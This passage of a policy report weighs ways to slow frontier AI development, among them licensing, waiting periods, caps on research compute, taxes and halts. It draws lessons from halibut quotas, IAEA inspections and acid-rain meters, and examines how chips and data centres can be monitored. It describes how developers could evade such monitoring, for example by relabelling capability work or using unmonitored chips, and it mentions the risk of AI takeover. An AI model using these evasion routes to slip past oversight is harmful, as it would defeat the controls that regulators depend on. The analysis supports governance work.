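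A high coverage threshold limits this problem. If a licence application cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion, and companies below the threshold would not need a licence. The burden would fall on companies just above the threshold, including those most likely to challenge the leaders. Formal models differ on whether fewer challengers would calm the race or worsen it.

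A regulator also has to judge systems that their developers understand better than it does. In June the Commerce Department acted on research from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also builds competing models. The research may have been sound, but the department would need its own testers to make sure that Amazon hadn't exaggerated. ARI argues that government should provide independent assessments itself until a reliable private market develops, and should always keep the authority to act if private assessors fail.

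Giving officials discretion also creates room for political abuse. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile government could misuse a risk-based regime more easily than a limit on compute, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. When the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models, the company was already on a Pentagon blacklist. Published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a judge would make political use of a licence harder. They would also give a careless developer more ways to contest a justified refusal, when each week of dispute could matter.

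## Can a rule limit the pace of development directly?

A pace limit restricts how fast every covered developer may advance, whether or not anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous, whereas a licensing authority slows a developer only while it examines a model. In Gan's model, a common pace limit works because no developer falls behind by accepting it. But a government has to limit something it can measure, such as waiting time or compute, and developers will look for ways to advance that it does not measure.

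### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

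In September, Amodei (2026) went further and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

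- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would have access like that of employees.
- A significantly more capable model would have to wait before it could help build the next one.
- Above certain capability thresholds, developers could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

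On the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each limit.

Others want development to stop. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 open letter, covered in the AI Safety Newsletter, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called in November 2026 for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely.

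### A wait before a model may build its successor

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety and security work. Regulators would have to check when a model finished training and what its developer then used it for.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how much AI is already speeding up research. If research doubles in speed with every six months of progress in the models that assist it, researchers who may use only models at least two months old work at 79% of the speed they could reach with the newest ones. The figure is 50% if the doubling takes two months and 94% if it takes two years. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development therefore have less reason to oppose a waiting period, as Lifland and colleagues point out. They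 suggest a wait of about nine months.

Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much delay Amodei's version would cause. The first two columns come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the last from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
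| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The agreement between the two is weak evidence because both used the same group's model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

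Even these estimates may be too high. Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could make ten improvements, none significant alone, and use each immediately. It could also describe capability research as safety research, or let an outside company use the new model to produce training data and then buy the data. It could also run the model on unmonitored chips. For this reason, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period requires an audited account of all the developer's compute.

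### A cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a developer's compute that goes into capability research. The developer would log every job on its chips, convert the use of different chips into a common unit, and count a job as capability research if it makes models more capable in any way. This includes training, experiments, producing data and running AI agents that help with any of these.

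In their example, capability research falls from 66% of the company's compute to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a rapid burst of progress driven by AI doing AI research. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to prepare a more durable policy.

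A simple formula shows how a cap slows research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company cuts the share of its compute used for research from 66% to 15% and keeps labour constant, progress falls to 51% of its earlier speed. If AI agents do all the work and run on the same restricted compute, labour falls too and progress drops to 23%. A cap would therefore become more effective as AI replaced human researchers. Tadepalli argues that much of Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from growth in research compute, not only from better AI assistance, which also favours limits on compute. The exponents in the equation behind these figures are assumptions, though he says the main result does not depend on this exact equation.

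If a developer's total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a cap of 15% of that total would, after about 13 months, allow as much compute for research as the company used before the cap. The regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or set the limit as a number of chips.

Classifying the work is harder than counting the chips. Research on controlling AI agents may also make them more useful, and a company could do such work and call it safety research. Lifland and colleagues propose reserving some compute, eventually perhaps 25%, for safety research whose code and results the company must publish. A developer that used this compute to advance capabilities would fund the work alone while its rivals shared the benefit. But the duty to publish code would make a company hesitate to experiment on its best models, so the safety research might become less relevant.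 Lifland and colleagues suggest starting at 5% and adjusting the exceptions before raising the figure.

A developer could also get around the cap by using the compute that serves customers to produce training data. It could train on its customers' conversations, or pay a "customer" to generate data with its model. Lifland and colleagues would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on data they retain from customers.

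An initial reduction in risk may also not require capping capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that can move compute to safety research from customers or from capability research, within limits on lost services and delay. Taking it from customers early in the takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. These results assume his baseline limit on lost services, and the remaining 51% risk is a good reason to consider stricter limits on development.

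The cap and the waiting period slow different stages of development. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) slightly favours the cap, which slows research immediately, over the wait, whose effect grows later, but it prefers combining them. A California bill, SB 27, would combine them from April 2027. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors. The bill would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. It would apply even to a research company with no revenue if it meets these thresholds, whereas the main duties of the FRONTIER Act would not cover such a company.

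### Taxes and tradable permits

A government could also tax developers on each computing operation they use in training. Developers would then decide which training runs were worth the money, but the tax would have to be very high to slow a race. In Gan's main case, a month's head start raises a developer's chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, the developer would pay up to $17 billion to gain that month. A tax that doubled the price of a $140 million training run would therefore raise revenue but hardly affect the pace of development.

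With tradable permits, the government fixes the total amount of training compute and lets developers buy and sell the right to use it, which leaves the price of that right uncertain. A fixed total suits a danger that rises steeply once compute passes some level, but the permits would go to whoever would pay most, probably the developer most eager to race. A leading developer could also buy permits just to keep them from its rivals.

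Both instruments measure training operations, so developers could evade them in the same ways as they could a compute threshold. A tax on every token a model processes would also cover longer reasoning, but it would fall mostly on ordinary customers. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore rejects token taxes as a main instrument in favour of a hard cap on total research compute, with a progressive tax below the cap.

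### A temporary halt

The simplest rule is a ban on improving frontier models. Lifland and colleagues suggest enforcing it by requiring all of a developer's compute to serve outside customers or stay idle. Inspectors would then not need to decide which research counts as safety research. A developer could still prepare by generating large amounts of training data before the halt began, and its staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

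A narrower halt that bans only large training runs would leave much more room for progress. If small experiments continued and algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, each unit of compute would be 1.7 times as effective after six months. If the developer's stock of chips also doubled, its first run after the halt could use 3.4 times as much effective compute as its last run before it. The developer would have reached the same scale without the halt. The public would go six months without new models, but the next one might be a larger jump, with no intermediate model to reveal problems.

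### Who pays for a slower pace?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that the requirements "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei largely answers this objection by limiting the requirements to frontier companies. But a cap on research compute could protect the leading companies in another way.

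Suppose developer A has a million chips and uses 30% of them for research, because it has many customers, while developer B has 300,000 and uses 90%. A then has 300,000 research chips and B has 270,000, so B can nearly keep up. If a rule capped research at 15% of each developer's chips, A would have 150,000 and B would have 45,000. A cap on the absolute number of research chips would not widen the gap in this way. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect Amodei's plans to cost the company much, though a single morning's trading is weak evidence.

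Slower progress also delays benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, gives this as a reason to develop AI at all. A research cap offsets part of this loss by leaving more compute for customers to use existing models. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes slowing down only if automated research crosses a danger threshold set in advance, and then moving resources into applications or making the research safer. This avoids slowing down too early, but it depends on someone detecting in time that the threshold has been crossed.

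An American rule would not bind foreign developers. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and catch up quickly after a pause. This argument depends on export controls continuing to restrict China's supply of chips. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects instead that Amodei's September plan would slow development too little. He had compared the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

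### What season limits did to halibut fishing

No country has yet tried any of these rules on AI, but fisheries have limited the pace of fishing for decades. They face the same two problems, since boats race each other for the catch and together can destroy the stock they all depend on.

An American and Canadian commission limits the total catch of Pacific halibut, a valuable flatfish, each year. Before 1995, anyone could fish for it off Alaska until the fleet reached the limit. As more and better-equipped boats joined, the fleet reached the limit sooner. The season in the main areas shrank from several months in the early 1970s to two or three openings a year by the early 1990s, most of them 24 hours long. Crews worked through storms without sleep and abandoned gear that went on killing fish. So much halibut arrived at once that processors had to freeze most of it.

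Suppose 100 boats each catch one tonne a day and the fleet's total catch is limited to 1,000 tonnes. The season then lasts ten days and each boat catches ten tonnes. If one owner doubles a boat's speed, the season lasts 9.9 days and that boat catches 19.8 tonnes. If all the owners do so, the season lasts five days and each boat catches ten tonnes again, but has a more expensive engine.

In 1995 the government gave boat owners individual quotas, each a percentage of the total catch, based on their past landings. This ended the race, because an owner with a right to ten tonnes gains nothing by catching them before anyone else. The season grew to about eight months, and the number of boats fell from roughly 3,400 to 2,000 in the first year. Before 1995, the total limit had already dealt with the commons problem by protecting the halibut reasonably well, but it had made the race worse.

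### Evidence from other fisheries

Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) tested whether catch shares generally lengthen fishing seasons in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*. They paired each of 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that did not, and compared changes in how landings were spread over the year. They found strong evidence that the shares lengthened seasons, though the effect varied between fisheries. The pairing removes trends common to both fisheries, such as changes in fuel prices. But boats that leave a newly regulated fishery may move to a neighbouring one and shorten its season, which would exaggerate the difference. Longer seasons also do not prove that fishing became safer.

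Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016) measured safety more directly in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*. They estimated that individual shares reduced the rate of fishing on days with high winds by 79% among sablefish boats on the American west coast. The crews took fewer risks, even though no rule required them to stay in port, because they no longer lost fish by waiting. A pace limit is supposed to have the same effect on AI developers.

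The evidence on fish stocks is more disputed. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) used catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted tradable individual quotas. It counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10% of its historical maximum. By 2003, about 27% of the fisheries without such quotas had collapsed, roughly twice the rate among those with them. The paper estimated that if all fisheries had adopted quotas in 1970, only 9% would have collapsed.

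Countries such as Iceland and New Zealand, which adopted quotas early, also had good fisheries science and enforcement. Costello and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing similar species and ecosystems and by following the same fisheries over time, but they could not remove every difference. Catches are also a poor measure of how many fish remain. And individual quotas normally come with a limit on the total catch, which may provide most of the protection for the stock. *Ecological indicators display reduced variation in North American catch share fisheries* (Essington, 2010) examined 15 fisheries and found little change in average fish stocks, although catches became steadier. The evidence that individual shares end a race is therefore stronger than the evidence that they protect the resource.

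### What an AI rule could borrow from a fish quota

A halibut quota guarantees its owner part of the catch, which is what the boats were racing for. AI developers race for commercial leadership, and none of the proposed pace limits guarantees anyone a share of that. Under a waiting period, a developer that finishes training a month earlier can still use its model a month earlier, so it has the same reason as before to cut corners during training. The closest equivalents to a quota would be an agreement to divide the market or a tax that redistributed the winner's profits. Antitrust law forbids the agreement, and no government has adopted such a tax.

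A cap on research compute limits only one input to AI development, like a limit on a fishery's boats rather than its catch. When Canada restricted the number of salmon boats on its Pacific coast in 1969, owners replaced small boats with larger, better-equipped ones, and the fleet's fishing power kept growing. AI developers under a cap would similarly hire more researchers and look for more efficient algorithms. By Tadepalli's formula, a company that halved its research compute would need about 76% more labour to keep the same pace, so a cap could still slow developers considerably if the regulator tightened it over time.

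Tradable compute permits could repeat the mistakes Alaska made when it introduced halibut quotas. The government gave the quotas to boat owners for free, while crew members received none and newcomers had to buy them. Free permits based on past training would similarly favor today's leading developers. An auction would avoid this, although the richest companies could still outbid everyone else.

Fishing quotas are also easier to enforce than limits on AI development. Officials can weigh halibut at the dock, and the main way to cheat is to throw small fish overboard to save the quota for more valuable ones. There is no comparable way to measure whether an AI experiment is safety research. Coastal countries can also keep foreign boats from fishing within 200 nautical miles of their shores, but a country that limits its own AI developers has no similar power over those abroad.

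Finally, biologists can survey a fish stock, which lets regulators correct a limit that was too high. Halibut stocks fell from the late 1990s despite the quotas, largely because the fish were growing more slowly, and the commission responded by reducing the catch. AI regulators have no comparable way to measure what pace is safe, and they might discover that their limit was too high only after an irreversible accident.

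## What can monitoring of chips and data centres detect?

A cap on research compute, a waiting period or a halt works only if someone can check what developers do with their chips. Governments already have reasonable tools for finding large data centres, but most tools for learning what the chips inside are computing are still at the design stage.

### How conspicuous is a training run?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, whereas a new algorithm fits in a small file. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) therefore considers it much easier to track newly made chips than to find those already sold. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which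 advocates an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

An Nvidia H100 chip, released in 2022, performs 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days if it runs at 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A training run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 32,000 of these chips for 90 days.

Nvidia's newer B300 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at the same numerical precision. If training again reaches 40% of this maximum, the same run needs fewer than half as many chips.

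| | H100 | B300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful operations per second | 4 × 10^14 | 9 × 10^14 |
| Chips needed for 10^26 operations in 90 days | 32,000 | 14,300 |
| Approximate power, with servers and cooling | 45 megawatts | 29 megawatts |

In late November 2026, a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price the run would cost about $220 million. A developer could roughly halve the number of chips again by training with less precise, 8-bit numbers. Or it could spread the work over a year and use only 3,500 B300s, but it would then fall behind rivals that finish the same work in three months.

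### Who has the chips, and where are they?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules and checking that nobody has undeclared chips or uses. The tools differ in which of these tasks they help with and in how close they are to being ready for use.

| Tool | What it can reveal | State in December 2026 |
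| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip sales records | First buyer and number of chips | In use |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of compute | In use, with new US duties since November |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Basic software exists, but no law requires it |
| Power and satellite data | Large data centres | In use |
| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Possible now |
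| Logs and sensors | What the chips computed | Mostly designs |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and projects | Possible now |

Sales records show who first bought a chip but not where it went next. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" to China. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). Chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies make for the Chinese market do not appear in American records.

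Cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, can check who their customers are and who owns them. They also know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for them. Thousands of chips working together for weeks suggest a training run, even if the provider never looks at the customer's data. But a front company can hide the real customer, and a developer with its own data centres has no provider to report it.

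A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can sign, and times the reply. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is within 750 km of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a poor connection also causes delays. If a chip stops replying, inspectors know that something may be wrong but not where the chip is.

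In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. A smuggler would have no reason to install it, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

Satellite images show large buildings, cooling equipment and substations, and electricity companies know who uses tens of megawatts. In April 2025 the nonprofit Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial thermal images of xAI's data centre in Memphis that showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the city's mayor had said that only 15 were running. A government can do more than a nonprofit. But images cannot distinguish a data centre that trains models from one that serves customers, and a 30-megawatt cluster inside an existing factory would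 be much harder to notice than a new campus. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

### What are the chips doing?

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and compare their serial numbers with sales records. To find out what the chips have been doing, they need evidence from the chips themselves. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper named after a language model, set out the design on which much later work builds:

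1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their logs.
4. The developer matches each fingerprint to one of its training records. The two sides then repeat parts of the training to confirm that it produces the logged model.
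5. From the confirmed records, inspectors work out how much compute each run used and whether it followed the rules.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose a company has declared a million chips and secretly used 32,000 (3.2%) of them for a forbidden run. The chance that n randomly chosen chips all miss the run is about (1 − 0.032)^n, so inspecting 71 chips gives a 90% chance of catching it, and inspecting 142 gives 99%. The sample size needed depends on the share of chips used in the run and hardly at all on the total, so inspecting a very large company need not take many more visits. However, the calculation assumes that the logs are genuine and the list of chips is complete. If the 32,000 chips are in an undeclared warehouse, sampling the declared ones will not find them, which is why Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory.

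The timing of inspections also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if inspectors come every three months and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that cheats can gain the equivalent of six weeks at full speed.

Nobody has yet built the full system. Many chips already have some of the security features it needs, such as a start-up check for altered software. But Baker and colleagues, writing two years after Shavit, still list as an unsolved problem the detection of training records designed to pass a check that reruns only part of the training. Older chips may also lack the necessary hardware.

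Inspectors could instead attach their own devices to a cluster. Network taps would record the data that chips exchange, and power meters would show how heavily the chips are used. Suppose a cluster could have performed 10^26 operations in 90 days, its owner declares jobs totalling 7 × 10^25, and the meters show that the cluster ran at full capacity throughout. The undeclared 3 × 10^25 operations are three times the European Union's threshold. Such devices could work with chips already in use, but someone has to design them so that neither side can tamper with them or use them to spy.

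People may be the best source of information available today. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each of 50 people independently had a 2% chance of reporting a secret run, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. With 200 people, it would be 98%. A government running a secret project would choose loyal staff and threaten them, so the real chances could be far lower. Staff interviews and ordinary espionage have the same weakness, though they might reveal a hidden site that would not appear in any chip log.

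### What monitoring misses

All these tools rely on detecting many chips in one place, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 10,700 in a year at the slowest rate and about 530 at the fastest. This range is too wide to predict how long a given monitoring threshold would remain useful.

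Developers can also train one model across several sites, and companies keep publishing better methods for doing so. Governments could monitor smaller clusters or look for unusual data traffic between sites, but both approaches are more intrusive and less reliable than monitoring a few large data centres.

Much AI research uses too little computing power for this monitoring to detect. A team can test a better algorithm on a small cluster and apply it later in a large run. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, since few people can advance the frontier and a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. Interviews would stop working once AI systems could do the research themselves.

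Monitoring is also much better suited to detecting the training of a model than its use. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful, and the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody has a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, because containing one afterwards could be prohibitively difficult.

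Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can tell in advance when chips will have spread too far. One of his proposals would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. This would make the chips easier to track, but it would also give more power to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build AI models or invest in the companies that do. Barnett describes the costs of his proposals as relatively small, but start-ups that want their own chips might disagree.

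### Privacy and trade secrets

A developer's model and training data are among its most valuable secrets, so it will resist any inspector who could leak them. Shavit's design therefore gives inspectors hashes, which are short codes computed from files. If two hashes match, the files are almost certainly the same, but nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. The partial repeats of training would run on computers that both sides trust. Inspectors would learn how much compute a run used without taking away a copy of the model.

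Foreign buyers also worry that a monitoring device might do more than monitor. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in chips it sold there, and Nvidia denied that any existed. A device that can report a chip's location might also help someone disable the chip. Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with tools that can both detect and punish violations, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

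Shavit leaves out personal computers to protect ordinary users, and Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. These limits are sensible while dangerous models need large clusters. If better algorithms let someone train such a model on much smaller machines, a government would have to choose between leaving those machines unmonitored and watching far more people. Shavit considers policing personal computers ethically unacceptable. Monitoring is thus a temporary measure that would work for longer if algorithms improved more slowly.

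### The American chip rules

Until November 2026, US export controls restricted the shipment of advanced chips to China but did not stop a Chinese company from renting them in another country. The Commerce Department had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in effect since 19 November, closes much of this gap:

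- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including indirect owners.
- A data centre that already supplied such companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.
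- Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence because of the risk of smuggling. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The amount counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, they would need over ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore covers customers who rent far less than a frontier-sized cluster. The rule also counts linked data centres together.

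The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos. This exemption is hard to enforce because the same chips can run a video recommender or train a language model, and checking a customer's identity does not show which the customer is doing. Enforcing it would require a kind of log or sensor that so far exists only as a design.

It is too early to measure the rule's effects. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times article. Its competitor Z.AI had hoped to release its GLM-5.5 model by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. American companies' defences against distillation had already delayed the model. Z.AI has also released a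 smaller model that it says performs as well as models three to four times its size. Restrictions on chips may therefore slow Chinese developers but also encourage them to build more efficient models, which would make monitoring chips less useful.

The rule doesn't cover American developers. A 2023 executive order required companies to report very large clusters and training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The US government therefore scrutinises American developers' chips less than those in a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers.

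The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, through inspections, companies' own declarations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and even if Nvidia can make chips report their location, stopping a determined government from faking the reports would be harder.

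Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a smuggler could move chips back before each visit. That version would also give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements.

The act was one of three chip bills that Congress considered adding to its annual defence bill. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, including the B300, to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, would tighten limits on China's access to AI chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

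### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with a similar problem, because the same technology can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and confirmed that the uranium Iraq had declared was still there. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enriching uranium for a weapon, both in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at secret sites elsewhere. The inspectors had no practical way to look in those buildings.

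National intelligence also missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) reports that American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the 1991 Gulf War began, and that inspectors later found more than twenty. Much of the nuclear programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the war and the United Nations gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. An Iraqi defector helped by describing the enrichment work.

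The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement now in force in more than 140 countries. These countries must declare much more, including nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places to settle a question, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium.

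Nobody knows how many secret programmes the protocol has deterred or failed to find. Its methods work at sites that inspectors can reach. In 1992, before the protocol existed, samples from North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But North Korea refused when the IAEA asked to see two more sites. In 2002, an Iranian exile group, rather than the inspectors, publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

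If inspectors of AI development only read the logs of declared data centres, they would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. They would need the right to visit other buildings at short notice, and some reason to suspect a particular one, such as a power bill or a tip from an employee. The supply of advanced chips is easier to monitor than that of uranium, because the chips come from a few factories while many countries can mine uranium. But past training is harder to detect than past enrichment. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, whereas a developer can copy a finished model onto a drive and wipe the chips. A 90-day training run could also be over before inspectors had agreed on where to look.

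### Meters on smokestacks

The US programme against acid rain shows how well monitoring can work when the regulator knows where every source is. From 1995, coal-fired power stations had to hold a tradable permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Instruments in their smokestacks measured the gas at least every 15 minutes, and the companies sent hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every quarter. If an instrument failed, the company lost money because it had to fill the gap with a deliberately high estimate, which rose the longer the gap lasted.

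Nearly all the plants complied. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2013) reports that power stations' SO2 emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while their coal-fired generation rose by 25%. Cheaper rail transport of low-sulphur coal explains part of the fall. The meters' role was to let the government enforce a cap without arguing with each company about how much it had emitted.

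The rule on missing data would transfer well to AI. If a chip stopped reporting, a regulator could assume it was running at full speed on capability research and deduct that computing time from the developer's cap. Developers would then have a reason to keep their monitors working, and the regulator would not have to prove that a failure was deliberate.

Continuous measurement also avoids the problem that compliance can slip between scheduled inspections. Some American air-quality monitors sample only once every six days, on dates that the EPA publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air near these monitors was dirtier on the days in between.

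But owners can falsify continuous readings too. In *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) compared smokestack data with satellite measurements after China tightened its sulphur dioxide limits in 2014. Plants under the strictest limits reported large cuts that the satellite measurements did not confirm. A power meter in an AI data centre would need a similar independent check, such as the electricity company's records. A smokestack monitor measures the pollutant itself, but even an accurate power meter would measure only electricity, so a regulator enforcing a cap on capability research would still have to find out what the chips were computing.

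## What can countries agree on, and what holds such agreements together?

A national law can slow a country's own developers but not those abroad. Opponents of regulation often conclude that a country that restrains its AI companies lets another country win. Supporters reply that most rules hold companies back less than this suggests, and that the leading countries could adopt the more restrictive ones together.

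### Do national rules give the lead away?

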